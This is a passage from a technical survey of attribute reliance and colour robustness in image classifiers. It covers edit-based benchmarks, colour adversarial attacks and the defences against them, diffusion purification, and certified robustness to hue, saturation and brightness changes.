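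| Network | Original | Busier background | Background from another photograph | Animal fills 5% of picture | Average drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.7 | 13.4 | 13.3 | 21.3 | 15.7 |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 82.0 | 13.6 | 15.3 | 25.5 | 19.0 |
| ResNet-50, trained on stylised images | 91.6 | 12.2 | 13.6 | 24.2 | 17.0 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 96.4 | 4.9 | 6.0 | 9.5 | 7.3 |
| CLIP, without ImageNet training | 80.0 | 15.3 | 20.1 | 25.3 | 19.1 |

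Li and colleagues conclude that adversarial training can make a network more sensitive to attributes. Their results clearly support this for size, position and rotation, but are mixed for backgrounds. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 lost about as much accuracy as the ordinary one when the background became busier, and less when it became plainer (4.8 points against 7.3). It did much worse with bold patterns, losing 49.5 points on a checked background, compared with 27.6 for the ordinary network.

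Stylised training, which Geirhos and colleagues had used to increase shape bias, did not help on average either. When a sea urchin was small, the network trained this way classified it as an acorn. The two have similar outlines, and the training had discouraged the network from using the texture that distinguishes them.

One error looks like reliance on a spurious feature. ResNet-50 correctly classified the original photograph of a night snake but labelled a version with a busier background "spider web". A heat map, which estimates how much each part of a picture contributed to the answer, highlighted the background. However, this is a single picture, and "spider web" is an ImageNet label, so the answer was partly right if the diffusion model drew something like a web.

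### LANCE: edits written by a language model

ImageNet-E tests only the attributes that its designers chose. Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues (2023), in *LANCE*, had a language model propose the edits:

1. A captioning model describes the photograph.
2. A language model, fine-tuned on about 600 examples, rewrites one part of the caption: the subject, the object, the background, an adjective or the type of image, such as photo or painting.
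3. A diffusion model edits the photograph to match the new caption and tries to leave the rest alone.

Automatic filters discard a caption if the new words are too close in meaning to the correct label. They also use CLIP to discard a picture if the change in the picture does not match the change in the caption.

The test began with 750 photographs, 50 from each of 15 ImageNet classes for which networks tend to rely heavily on context. It produced 781 edited images. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The fourth column gives results for a simpler method that replaced a random word in the caption.

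| Network | Original | Reconstructed | Random word changed | LANCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.9 | 79.9 | 78.8 | 74.0 |
| ViT-B | 85.4 | 85.4 | 81.9 | 79.0 |
| ConvNeXt | 85.4 | 85.2 | 85.8 | 81.2 |
| CLIP | 56.3 | 55.9 | 50.1 | 48.3 |

Accuracy barely fell on the reconstructions, so the diffusion model's redrawing probably did not cause the drops of 4 to 8 points. But two other things could have contributed.

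First, Prabhu and colleagues compared average accuracy on all the edited images with average accuracy on all the originals, rather than pairing each edited image with its original. Some classes had many more edited images than others. If those classes were harder to begin with, accuracy would fall even if the edits had no effect. The reconstructions keep the original mix of classes, so testing on them can't detect this problem.

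Second, some edits changed the correct answer. For the class "space bar", one edit replaced a typewriter with a stapler, which has no space bar. Fifteen people checked 50 edited images and found the original label still plausible about 95 per cent of the time. If ResNet-50 got every image in the other 5 per cent wrong, its accuracy would fall by about 4 points, most of its 5.8-point drop. Fifty images are too few to estimate the 5 per cent figure precisely.

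The findings about particular classes are more informative than the overall drop. Prabhu and colleagues grouped similar word changes within a class and looked for groups that changed the predicted probability a lot. ResNet-50's confidence in "dog sled" fell sharply when the huskies were replaced with another breed, even one that often pulls sleds. Its confidence in "howler monkey" depended on the colour of the background. Prabhu and colleagues didn't test adversarially trained networks, so their results don't show whether adversarial training would reduce reliance on such cues.

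### Why a successful attack is weak evidence of reliance

An attack searches for the worst case, so it can succeed on almost every photograph even when the edited attribute rarely affects the classifier's predictions. Its success rate is therefore a poor measure of what the classifier usually relies on. Suppose a classifier fails on 1 per cent of the possible backgrounds for each photograph. Changing the background at random would lower accuracy by one point, but an attacker who could try 500 random backgrounds per photograph would find a failure for 1 − 0.99^500, or 99 per cent, of the photographs.

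In *ImageNet-E*, making backgrounds busier lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by 13.4 points, while having the diffusion model draw backgrounds to mislead a separate classifier lowered it by 29.9 points. Liu and colleagues' optimised edits, which left a robust Swin-L about 5 per cent accurate, likewise show a worst case found by search rather than the average effect of an edit.

An edit may also change more than one attribute, and avoiding the search does not solve this problem. When LANCE changed "woman" to "lifeguard", the diffusion model also made the person more muscular and changed their apparent gender. Changing "people" to "athletes" altered their apparent race. In a photograph labelled "miniskirt", making a woman middle-aged also changed her clothes, which matter a great deal for that label. The blue road that accompanied the answer "tench" is ambiguous for the same reason.

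### Correcting for entangled edits with human annotation

Attributes are entangled if editing one tends to change another. In *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) dealt with this by asking people to describe every edited face.

In 2018, Buolamwini and Gebru tested commercial programs that label faces as male or female, using portraits of members of parliament. The programs made far more errors on dark-skinned women than on other groups. But skin colour was correlated with hair length in those portraits, and almost no light-skinned women had short hair, so the errors could have come from skin colour, hair length or both. A later study set out to re-examine the finding.

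Balakrishnan and colleagues used StyleGAN2, a generator that turns a list of numbers into a face. People rated 5,000 generated faces, and the researchers fitted a linear model to the ratings to find a direction in the space of those numbers for each attribute. Moving along the "hair length" direction lengthens the hair. At first, moving towards shorter hair also made faces look more masculine, so the researchers removed the part of each direction shared with the others.

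They then made 1,000 sets of eight faces, with one face for each combination of light or dark skin, short or medium-length hair, and male or female appearance. Five people rated each attribute of every face, including ones that the generator was not supposed to change, such as facial hair and make-up. They used these ratings instead of the generator's settings as the record of what each picture showed. After removing unclear and fake-looking faces, and those of children and teenagers, they had 5,335 images.

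With the ratings, a regression can separate the attributes:

error = β0 + β1 × (long hair) + β2 × (beard) + … + noise

Each attribute is 1 if present and 0 if absent. β1 estimates how much long hair changes the error when the other attributes stay the same. (The main analysis used logistic regression, which predicts the log odds of an error instead.)

Suppose long hair raises the error on men's faces by 8 points and a beard lowers it by 16. If the edit that lengthens hair also adds a beard to half the men, the average change is 8 − 0.5 × 16 = 0, and hair length seems to have no effect. A regression that includes beards can recover both effects. StyleGAN2 did sometimes add beards when it lengthened men's hair, and Balakrishnan and colleagues think this is why long hair seemed to make little difference to the raw error rates for men.

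They applied the method to two ResNet-50 classifiers they had trained. On the parliamentary portraits, both made the most errors on dark-skinned women, as the commercial systems had. On the generated faces, skin colour had a negligible effect after adjustment, while facial hair, apparent gender, make-up, hair length and age had significant effects. Adding photographs of short-haired women and long-haired men of all skin colours should therefore help more than adding photographs of dark-skinned women alone.

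The regression can adjust only for attributes that someone has recorded. Balakrishnan and colleagues noticed too late that the generator tended to add earrings when it made a dark-skinned face look female. The earrings may have made those faces easier to classify, which could have hidden a real effect of skin colour. They also did not run the commercial systems on the generated faces, so the result does not show why those systems failed. Even if hair length is the cause, a system can still make more mistakes on dark-skinned women in practice.

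This amount of annotation is affordable. The study paid annotators about $6,200, or 1.2 cents per rating, for 520,000 ratings collected in about ten hours. *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition* (2023) extends the approach to systems that decide whether two photographs show the same person, again with people checking the synthetic faces.

### Stress tests of multimodal models

Edits can also test whether a multimodal model's answer depends on the picture or on what the model learned in training. In these tests the edit changes the correct answer, and the model fails if its answer stays the same. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) added a fifth leg to mammals, a third leg to birds and a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo, then asked models to count the legs or stripes.

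Five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, answered every question about the unmodified images correctly. On the seven edited tasks their average accuracy was 17 per cent, and on questions about animals' legs it was 2 per cent. The average drops to 11 per cent without the yes-or-no questions about optical illusions, on which the models scored 51 per cent, roughly what guessing would give. About three-quarters of the time, the models gave the familiar but wrong answer. GPT-5 and Grok-4 also did poorly.

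The models' errors did not seem to come mainly from their image encoders, because a simple classifier that Vo and colleagues trained on the encoders' output got the leg counts right 95 per cent of the time. Removing the background raised the models' average accuracy across the tasks from 17 to 38 per cent, which suggests that the background made the models more likely to give the familiar answer.

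Image generators also tend to produce the familiar version of an object. When Vo and colleagues asked Gemini 2.0 Flash for an Audi with five rings, it often drew the usual four, so people had to review every picture. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) also reports many rejected edits in tests with unusual leg counts, directions and colours. As a control, the study uses the same image model to redraw the ordinary pictures, so that they come from the same source as the edited ones. According to its title, examples in the prompt can help models overcome their training priors, but Vo and colleagues found that such examples did not help.

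*Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) uses edits to check a model's explanations. The method has a model explain its answer, edits the things the explanation mentions, and repeats the question. If the answer does not change in a way that fits the edits, the explanation probably did not describe what the model relied on.

An AI agent can also run the whole investigation. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) describes SAIA, an agent that proposes a feature a model might rely on, generates and edits images to test the idea, and revises it if the results don't fit. On 130 models with deliberately planted dependencies, SAIA's descriptions predicted the models' behaviour better than those from simpler methods. SAIA found both attributes in four out of five cases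 when a model required two at once, but in only one out of five when either was enough.

SAIA also found that CLIP recognises teachers partly by their classrooms, and that YOLOv8, an object detector, gives pedestrians higher scores when there is a crosswalk. The pedestrian result is more worrying, because a person in the road is a pedestrian with or without a crosswalk, whereas even people might not recognise a teacher without a classroom.

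### Checking the findings on real photographs

SAIA tests its conclusions on newly generated images, so a quirk of the image generator could affect both the discovery and the check. A better test would use the edits to predict which real photographs a model will get wrong, then test the model on them. For the dog-sled result, this would require photographs of sleds pulled by huskies and by other breeds, with similar snow and camera angles.

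The studies above offer only partial checks of this kind. Prabhu and colleagues report that Hard ImageNet, a set of real photographs with the objects outlined, also points to background colour as a cue for "howler monkey", but they have no such confirmation for dog breeds. Balakrishnan and colleagues compared their generated faces with the parliamentary portraits and found more errors on women in both. The portraits included too few short-haired, light-skinned women to settle the disagreement about skin colour.

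In *ImageNet-E*, Li and colleagues tried to repair the weakness they had found by training a ResNet-50 with randomly swapped backgrounds, using the 8,781 training photographs that had outlines. Its accuracy rose from 77.5 to 79.0 per cent on ImageNet's own test photographs, from 65.7 to 67.2 on a newer collection, and from 6.5 to 9.4 on photographs chosen because classifiers find them hard. The repair therefore helped on real photographs, but this doesn't establish that reliance on backgrounds had caused the original errors, since swapping backgrounds also adds variety to the training data. Comparing the networks trained with and without swapped backgrounds on photographs of animals in unusual places would test that more directly.

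## Training classifiers to withstand colour changes

Adversarial training mainly protects a classifier against the kinds of change it trains on, so one defence against colour attacks is to train on recoloured images. Random colour shifts in the training data help, but Hosseini and Poovendran's search could still fool such a network on many images. In *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness*, Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues (2022) instead searched during training for colour changes that fool the classifier. Their method, generalised adversarial training, combines these changes with rotation and pixel noise.

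### Six changes and their limits

| Change | What the attack does | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Hue | Adds an angle to every hue | −180° to 180°, the whole colour wheel |
| Saturation | Multiplies HSV saturation by a factor | 0.7 to 1.3 |
| Brightness | Adds a number to every RGB value | −0.2 to 0.2 |
| Contrast | Multiplies every RGB value by a factor | 0.7 to 1.3 |
| Rotation | Turns the picture | −10° to 10° |
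| Pixel noise | Changes each RGB value separately | 8/255 on CIFAR-10, 4/255 on ImageNet |

Hue can shift to any value, but saturation can change much less than in the original hue–saturation shift, which could add or remove all of an image's saturation.

The attack adjusts each parameter δ in gradient steps:

δ becomes δ + α × sign(gradient of the loss with respect to δ), cut off at the limits

The sign is +1 or −1, so every step has the same length α. In the tests, the attack took ten steps for each change, with a step length of 45° for hue and 0.075 for the saturation factor (an eighth of the permitted range in each case). If the saturation factor starts at 1.1 and more saturation keeps raising the loss, the factor goes to 1.175, then 1.25, and stops at the upper limit of 1.3. The attack applies that change and moves on to the next.

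Adjusting all the parameters together weakened the attack. Against a CIFAR-10 network trained on pixel attacks, the success rate of the six-part attack fell from 95.8 to 72.0 per cent, counting only images the network had originally classified correctly.

### Why the order matters

The order in which an attack applies colour changes can change the result. Suppose an attack multiplies a pixel value of 0.8 by 1.5 and also subtracts 0.3. Multiplying first gives 1.2, which clipping reduces to 1, and subtracting then gives 0.7. Subtracting first gives 0.5, and multiplying then gives 0.75. Both changes exceed the limits in the table, but order can matter within the limits too. With a factor of 1.3 and a subtraction of 0.2, the result is 0.8 if the attack multiplies first and 0.78 if it subtracts first.

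Six changes can come in 720 orders. To avoid trying them all, the attack keeps a grid of weights, with a row for each position in the sequence and a column for each change. Each row and column adds up to 1. At each position, the attack blends the results of all the changes using the weights in that row. In the two-change example, if the first row gave multiplying a weight of 0.7 and subtracting a weight of 0.3, the pixel would become 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85.

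The blended image lets the attack compute how each weight affects the loss. The attack raises the weights that increase the loss, rescales the rows and columns so each adds up to 1 again, and picks the order that best fits the weights. It repeats these steps up to five times. Compared with a random order, the search raised the success rate by an average of 9 points on CIFAR-10 and 7 on ImageNet.

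Against an ImageNet network trained on pixel attacks, shifting the hue and then adding pixel noise succeeded 72.3 per cent of the time, compared with 64.6 per cent for adding the noise first. A likely reason is that recolouring disturbs a noise pattern designed for the original colours.

### Lp-robust networks under the same limits

Hsiung and colleagues began with networks already trained on pixel attacks, because generalised training from scratch was unstable. The table shows the percentage accuracy of ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-10. The combined attacks use the order found by search.

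| Training | Unaltered | Hue | Saturation | Brightness | Contrast | Rotation | Pixel noise | All except noise | All six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2 | 81.8 | 94.0 | 92.1 | 93.7 | 88.1 | 0.0 | 44.2 | 0.0 |
| On pixel attacks | 87.0 | 70.8 | 84.8 | 77.0 | 79.9 | 79.5 | 53.5 | 21.3 | 3.7 |
| Generalised | 82.3 | 81.2 | 80.8 | 80.1 | 79.7 | 78.3 | 42.7 | 66.0 | 18.8 |

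The Lp-robust network was less accurate than the ordinary one under every attack without pixel noise. Its lower starting accuracy explains only part of this, since the brightness attack lowered its accuracy by 10.0 points and the ordinary network's by 3.1. Three Lp-robust networks of another design were only 8 to 10 per cent accurate under the five changes without noise, compared with 29.9 per cent for an ordinary network of that design.

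The results on ImageNet, again for ResNet-50, include a test of hue and saturation together.

| Training | Unaltered | Hue | Hue and saturation | All except noise | Pixel noise | All six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1 | 50.9 | 45.8 | 20.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| On pixel attacks | 62.4 | 38.1 | 33.9 | 9.0 | 33.5 | 2.8 |
| Generalised | 60.0 | 51.0 | 48.2 | 38.9 | 25.2 | 11.8 |

Compared with training on pixel attacks alone, generalised training raised accuracy under the five changes by 45 points on CIFAR-10 and 30 on ImageNet. It lowered accuracy by 2 to 5 points on unaltered images and by 8 to 11 points under pixel noise.

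The gain is much smaller compared with an ordinary network if the attacker changes only colour. When hue and saturation were both changed, the generalised ImageNet network was 2.4 points more accurate than the ordinary one, but it was 16 points less accurate on unaltered photographs. Its advantage appears mainly when the attacker also changes brightness, contrast and angle, or adds noise. The loss of accuracy on unaltered images also depends on the data. On SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, the ordinary network was 95.4 per cent accurate on unaltered images, and generalised training lowered this by only 2 points. It raised accuracy under the five changes from 68.7 to 82.8 per cent.

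Training on random changes gives much of the gain without a search for the worst colours. In one comparison, Hsiung and colleagues applied random combinations of the five changes to the training images and then trained on pixel attacks as usual. This network was 47.5 per cent accurate under the five changes, compared with 8.1 per cent for the TRADES network from which it started and 67.8 per cent for a generalised network of the same design. Random changes thus gave about two-thirds of the improvement, with slightly better accuracy on unaltered images (85.4 per cent compared with 83.4).

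The training and the tests used the same six changes with the same limits, so these results don't show whether the protection extends to other colour attacks. It may not, since training on Zhao and colleagues' colour filter barely helped against ReColorAdv.

### How close the search comes to the worst case

The accuracies in both tables are upper limits, and the hue attack looks particularly weak. It fooled the ordinary CIFAR-10 network on 14.4 per cent of the images the network had classified correctly, about as often as a single random hue shift fooled VGG16 in Hosseini and Poovendran's test. A search that moves in steps of 45° tries only a handful of hues and can jump back and forth across the worst one. The generalised ImageNet network's accuracy under the hue attack varied by about 2.5 points between runs, which suggests that the starting point matters. Because hue has only one parameter,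 a researcher could try every whole degree.

Gradient steps work better on some networks than on others, so a weak search could distort the comparison. However, Kihara and colleagues rotated hues by fixed angles without a search, and their adversarially trained network also lost more accuracy than the ordinary one. The disadvantage of Lp-robust networks is therefore probably real, although its size is uncertain.

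Sun and colleagues used the same limits on colour and rotation to look for a network design that resists these changes without adversarial training. They trained one large network that contained all the candidate designs, then used an evolutionary algorithm to select and recombine the most robust ones. On CIFAR-10, their final design was 12.5 per cent accurate under a combined attack with pixel noise of 1/255, compared with 11.4 per cent for the next best. Under the hue attack it scored 79.7 per cent, and six of the ten other designs did better. Each colour attack took only one gradient step, so a stronger attack could lower all these figures. Changing the design alone seems to offer little protection.

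### Training on perceptual distance

Naming every change in advance is difficult, so Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, trained on any change that keeps the image perceptually close to the original. They measured closeness with the neural-network measure LPIPS. Perceptual adversarial training solves this problem:

minimise over θ the average of [ max of L(θ, x′, y) over all x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε ]

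During training, an approximate search looks for x′ by maximising the loss minus a penalty, λ × max(0, d − ε), where d is the LPIPS distance and ε is its limit. The weight λ rises from 1 to 10, so the search can go past the limit at first, but the penalty for doing so grows. The network that measures distance can be the classifier itself or a separate AlexNet.

The table gives accuracy in per cent. ImageNet-100 contains a tenth of ImageNet's classes. Under "Every attack", an image counts as correct only if the network classifies it correctly under each of ReColorAdv, two kinds of pixel attack and the StAdv warp. For ImageNet-100, the network must also classify it correctly under an attack on the JPEG representation.

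| Training | CIFAR-10, unaltered | CIFAR-10, ReColorAdv | CIFAR-10, every attack | ImageNet-100, unaltered | ImageNet-100, ReColorAdv | ImageNet-100, every attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.8 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 89.1 | 2.4 | 0.0 |
| On L-infinity attacks | 86.8 | 54.5 | 1.0 | 81.7 | 37.5 | 0.5 |
| On ReColorAdv | 93.4 | 65.0 | 0.0 | 90.1 | 69.3 | 0.0 |
| Perceptual, distance from the classifier | 82.4 | 71.0 | 21.9 | 72.6 | 45.1 | 32.5 |
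| Perceptual, distance from AlexNet | 71.6 | 67.5 | 27.8 | 75.7 | 40.8 | 25.5 |

On CIFAR-10, perceptual training protected networks against ReColorAdv better than training on ReColorAdv did, even without using that attack. Laidlaw and colleagues suspected that training on a wider range of changes helps a network on new images. To test this, they doubled ReColorAdv's limits during training, and accuracy under the standard attack rose from 65.0 to 81.2 per cent. Accuracy on unaltered images was still 92.0 per cent.

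A defender who knows that the attacker will use ReColorAdv should therefore train on it, which lowers accuracy on unaltered images only slightly, if at all. But the resulting networks have almost no protection against some other attacks. On ImageNet-100, an L-infinity attack reduced the accuracy of the network trained on ReColorAdv to 0.2 per cent. Perceptual training protects against a mixture of attacks but lowers accuracy on unaltered images by 12 to 23 percentage points.

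That protection does not extend to large hue shifts. When Hsiung and colleagues tested a perceptually trained CIFAR-10 network under their hue attack, it was 64.3 per cent accurate, compared with 81.8 per cent for the ordinary network and 70.8 per cent for one trained on pixel attacks. When all five changes other than noise were combined, its accuracy was 17.5 per cent. A shift that turns a red car green probably lies outside the LPIPS limit used in training, whereas ReColorAdv's changes are much smaller.

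People can still notice these smaller changes, however. Laidlaw and colleagues showed people two photographs for one second each and asked whether they were the same. When one photograph had been altered by ReColorAdv at the limit used in the table (0.06), people called 42 per cent of the pairs different, compared with 11 per cent for an L-infinity attack of 4/255 and 4 per cent for identical pairs.

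### Building hue shifts into the network

In *Color Equivariant Convolutional Networks*, Lengyel, Strafforello and colleagues (2023) built a network with hue-equivariant layers, meaning that shifting the hue of the input rearranges a layer's output in a predictable way. They did this by giving each colour filter three copies, with hues 120° apart.

A filter can detect red by multiplying a pixel's red, green and blue values by (1, −0.5, −0.5) and adding the results. Its copies use (−0.5, 1, −0.5) for green and (−0.5, −0.5, 1) for blue. A red car's pixel, (0.8, 0.2, 0.2), gives the responses 0.6, −0.3 and −0.3. If a hue shift turns it into (0.2, 0.8, 0.2), the responses become −0.3, 0.6 and −0.3. The same numbers appear in a different order, so the network can apply what it has learned about red cars to green ones. The order also preserves the colour information that greyscale input lacks.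 A later layer can discard the colour by keeping only the largest response, which is 0.6 in both cases.

Lengyel and colleagues tested the networks at many hue shifts and averaged the results. The equivariant networks below use the copied filters only in their first two main stages. Colour jitter means random colour changes during training. Flowers-102 is a collection of flower photographs. The figures are accuracies in per cent.

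| Network | CIFAR-10, original | CIFAR-10, shifted | Flowers-102, original | Flowers-102, shifted | ImageNet, original | ImageNet, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.7 | 85.3 | 66.8 | 13.4 | 69.7 | 54.7 |
| Equivariant | 93.9 | 91.4 | 68.4 | 33.3 | 70.0 | 62.3 |
| Ordinary with jitter | 93.0 | 92.9 | 68.8 | 68.4 | 69.4 | 67.1 |
| Equivariant with jitter | 93.9 | 93.8 | 71.7 | 71.4 | 69.4 | 68.7 |

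The equivariant design helped without lowering accuracy on the original images, but colour jitter alone helped more. Using both gave the best results under hue shifts. These results are averages, but an attacker looks for the worst hue for each image. On the flower images, the equivariant network without jitter was most accurate at shifts of 0° and ±120°, where its copied filters match the shift exactly, so an attacker would try the hues in between.

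Rotating a filter's hue by other angles also pushes some colours outside the valid RGB range. Yang, O'Mahony and Allen-Blanchette (2024), in *Learning Color Equivariant Representations*, avoided this by shifting the hue of the input image instead of the filter. This reduced the mismatch between the expected and actual outputs by a factor of more than 1,000. They also extended the method to saturation and lightness.

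The saturation version lowered the error from 28.9 to 16.1 per cent on tissue images from a hospital that was not in the training data. On ordinary photographs it could increase the error, which rose from 32.7 to 41.6 per cent on Caltech-101, a collection of images of everyday objects. A hue version reduced the error on car models from 25.4 to 20.4 per cent, probably because a car's model doesn't depend on its colour. Neither paper on equivariant networks tested them against a colour attack.

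### Cleaning recoloured images with diffusion models

A diffusion purifier such as DiffPure adds random noise to the image and then uses a diffusion model to remove the noise, which is meant to remove the adversarial pattern too.

Noise hides fine patterns much better than it hides colour shifts. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 at each pixel covers an adversarial change of 0.03 at a single pixel. But averaged over a patch of 16 by 16 pixels, the noise has a standard deviation of only about 0.02, so a colour shift of 0.2 across the patch remains obvious. The diffusion model is then unlikely to restore the original colour. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022), which introduced DiffPure, acknowledges that the method cannot defend against colour-related corruptions because diffusion models are sensitive to colour.

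Purification can even make recoloured images harder to classify. *Diffusion or Non-Diffusion Adversarial Defenses* describes a test on ImageNet photographs recoloured with a colour-transfer method.

 

*Diffusion or Non-Diffusion Adversarial Defenses* (2025) reports that three diffusion purifiers, including DiffPure, lost about twice as much accuracy on recoloured images as MAEP, a purifier that does not use diffusion. The new colours were not optimised to fool the classifier, so the test measures sensitivity to ordinary recolouring rather than resistance to attack.

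Attackers can use a diffusion model to alter texture and attributes as well as colour. *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models* (2025) explains that they can take the same model the purifier uses and steer it, as it generates the picture, towards a result that fools the classifier. The picture already looks like the model's normal output, so the purifier has trouble removing what the attacker added. Blurring the picture before purification helped on CIFAR-10.

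The survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) describes attacks that defeat diffusion purifiers by computing gradients through the whole denoising process, one segment at a time to save memory. The blurring defence makes such attacks harder by blocking those gradients. It would not hinder the hue–saturation shift in the same way, because that attack needs only the classifier's labels.

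## Proving that a colour change cannot alter the prediction

If an attack on a classifier fails, a better search might still succeed. Certified robustness rules this out for a given image by proving that no change in a stated set, such as all hue shifts of up to 60° or all brightness changes of up to 0.3, alters the prediction. A deterministic method gives a guarantee that is certain, while a probabilistic method has a small, known chance of giving a false one.

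### Why few parameters help

Suppose a classifier for two-pixel images computes 2 × (first pixel) − (second pixel) and answers "frog" if the result is positive. The image (0.5, 0.3) scores 0.7. A uniform brightness change adds the same number b to both pixels:

score = 2 × (0.5 + b) − (0.3 + b) = 0.7 + b

If b lies between −0.3 and 0.3, the score is at least 0.4, so no brightness change in that range can alter the answer.

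The smallest L-infinity bound that contains all these changes lets each pixel move by 0.3 independently. An attacker could then darken the first pixel to 0.2 and brighten the second to 0.6, which gives a score of −0.2. No proof for the whole bound can succeed, because the classifier fails inside it.

The problem is worse for hue. Turning a red car green moves some pixel values by 0.6, and an Lp bound that large contains almost any picture. A useful proof has to use the fact that one number controls the change to every pixel. The colour proofs below therefore cover only a single change to the whole image, not attacks that recolour each region separately.

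### Why testing a grid of hues is not a proof

Even with only one parameter, getting a thousand test hues right does not prove that the classifier is right for every hue. Hue varies continuously, so the classifier could fail between two tested values. Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues (2019) note in *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations* that the same is true of rotation, where correct answers at 30° and 30.00009° do not rule out a mistake in between.

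Testing a grid of hues can prove that no hue in between changes the prediction if there is a known limit on how fast the scores change with hue. For example, if the correct label leads by 0.5 at two hues 2° apart, and the lead can change by at most 0.4 per degree, then the lead never falls below 0.1 between them, because every hue there is within 1° of a tested one. However, the limits that researchers can prove for deep networks are usually too loose to help.

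For hue alone, testing every different file that a hue change can produce would also be a proof, because ordinary image files store each red, green or blue value on a 256-level scale. Over one full turn of the colour wheel, each value rises once and falls once, which takes at most 510 steps. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 such values, so a full turn produces at most about 1.6 million different files. For a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels the limit is about 77 million, and adding saturation makes the number far larger.

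### Semantify-NN: putting the colour change inside the network

Semantify-NN, by Mohapatra and colleagues, adds layers that perform the colour change in front of the classifier. The combined network takes the size of the hue shift as its input and treats the photograph as fixed. Existing tools for Lp bounds can then handle a small range of hue shifts as a small range of inputs.

The new layers use the same building block as many classifiers, a unit that outputs max(0, x). Write h for a pixel's hue after the shift, on a scale from 0 to 6, and σi for max(0, h − i). The new red value is:

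red = m + d × (1 − σ1 + σ2 + σ4 − σ5)

Here m is the smallest of the pixel's three original values and d is the largest minus the smallest. Green and blue have similar formulas. For the red car's pixel, (0.8, 0.2, 0.2), m is 0.2 and d is 0.6. A shift of 1.5, or 90°, gives σ1 = 0.5 and makes the other terms zero, so red falls to 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.5. Green rises to 0.8, and the pixel becomes a yellowish green.

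The verification tool then works through the network layer by layer and encloses the output of each unit between two straight lines. This gives a lower limit on the correct label's lead over a rival label. If that limit is above zero, the proof succeeds.

Bounding max(0, x) with straight lines loses precision. For inputs between −1 and 1, the upper line rises from 0 to 1. At x = 0 the true output is 0, but the line allows values up to 0.5. Errors like this accumulate over the layers, so the proof can fail even when the classifier is robust.

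Splitting the range of hue shifts reduces the error. If one part covers inputs from −1 to 0 and another covers 0 to 1, the unit's output is exactly a straight line in each, so there is no error. Mohapatra and colleagues prove that one pass of such a tool also covers every weighted average of the images in the range, which is a second reason to split. Red paint and its opposite on the colour wheel, (0.2, 0.8, 0.8), average to grey, so a single pass over half the wheel would also have to cover a grey car. Splitting avoids this, but each part needs its own pass, so the time grows with the number of parts.

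### Certified ranges for hue, saturation and lightness

Mohapatra and colleagues tested small networks on CIFAR-10 and on GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs. The table gives the average certified range over 200 images, with hue in degrees and the other two properties on a scale from 0 to 1. The "pixel bound" column gives the result of bounding the colour change separately for each pixel. The last column gives the smallest change that fooled the network in a grid search.

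| Network | Property | Pixel bound | Extra layers | Extra layers and splitting | Grid attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | Hue | 2.8° | 24° | 108° | 118° |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | Saturation | 0.019 | 0.169 | 0.389 | 0.404 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | Lightness | 0.002 | 0.080 | 0.273 | 0.303 |
| GTSRB, fully connected | Hue | 5.5° | 46° | 139° | 143° |
| GTSRB, fully connected | Saturation | 0.020 | 0.380 | 0.435 | 0.444 |
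| GTSRB, fully connected | Lightness | 0.005 | 0.134 | 0.332 | 0.365 |

The true limit lies between the last two columns, so better proofs could extend the certified ranges only slightly for these networks. The gap was wider for a fully connected CIFAR-10 network, with a certified hue range of 58° and a successful attack at 87°.

The ranges are less impressive than they look, for two reasons. The tests used random target labels, so each range only guarantees that the prediction won't switch to one particular wrong label. The range that is safe against every wrong label would be the same or shorter. The CIFAR-10 networks were also only 60 to 70 per cent accurate on unaltered images.

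### Reaching ImageNet by choosing better splits

Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen (2022), in *Boosting Robustness Verification of Semantic Feature Neighborhoods*, made deterministic proofs practical for larger networks by splitting the range of changes more carefully. If the parts are all the same width, a verifier wastes time where the proof is easy and fails where it is hard. Their method, VeeP, uses the outcome of earlier steps to predict how wide the next part should be.

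It models the speed of the proof, meaning the width proved per second, as:

speed = α × δ × exp(−β × δ)

δ is the width of the part, and VeeP estimates α and β as it goes. A very narrow part proves little, and the time for a wide one grows exponentially. The formula peaks at δ = 1/β, so if β were 20, the best width would be 0.05. VeeP takes the fastest width at which it also expects the proof to succeed.

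Under a 90-minute limit, VeeP verified on average at least 96 per cent of the certifiable range in 29 minutes, while equal splitting verified 73 per cent in about an hour. The tests covered brightness, contrast, hue, saturation and lightness, on networks that included ResNets for CIFAR-10 and AlexNet for ImageNet. For AlexNet, Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen proved that the prediction stayed the same across ranges of hue, saturation and lightness for individual ImageNet photographs. These proofs cover full-size pictures, but AlexNet dates from 2012 and is much smaller and less accurate than the ImageNet networks that colour attacks usually target.

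### TSS: a vote over random colour changes

Probabilistic methods work on larger networks because they use only the network's outputs. *TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020) builds on randomised smoothing, which turns any classifier into a smoothed one. The smoothed classifier runs the original on many randomly altered copies of the image and returns the most common label. The guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier, not to the original.

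For brightness, the random change comes from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If the winning label has a share of at least pA and every other label has at most pB, no brightness change smaller than R can alter the result:

R = (σ / 2) × (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

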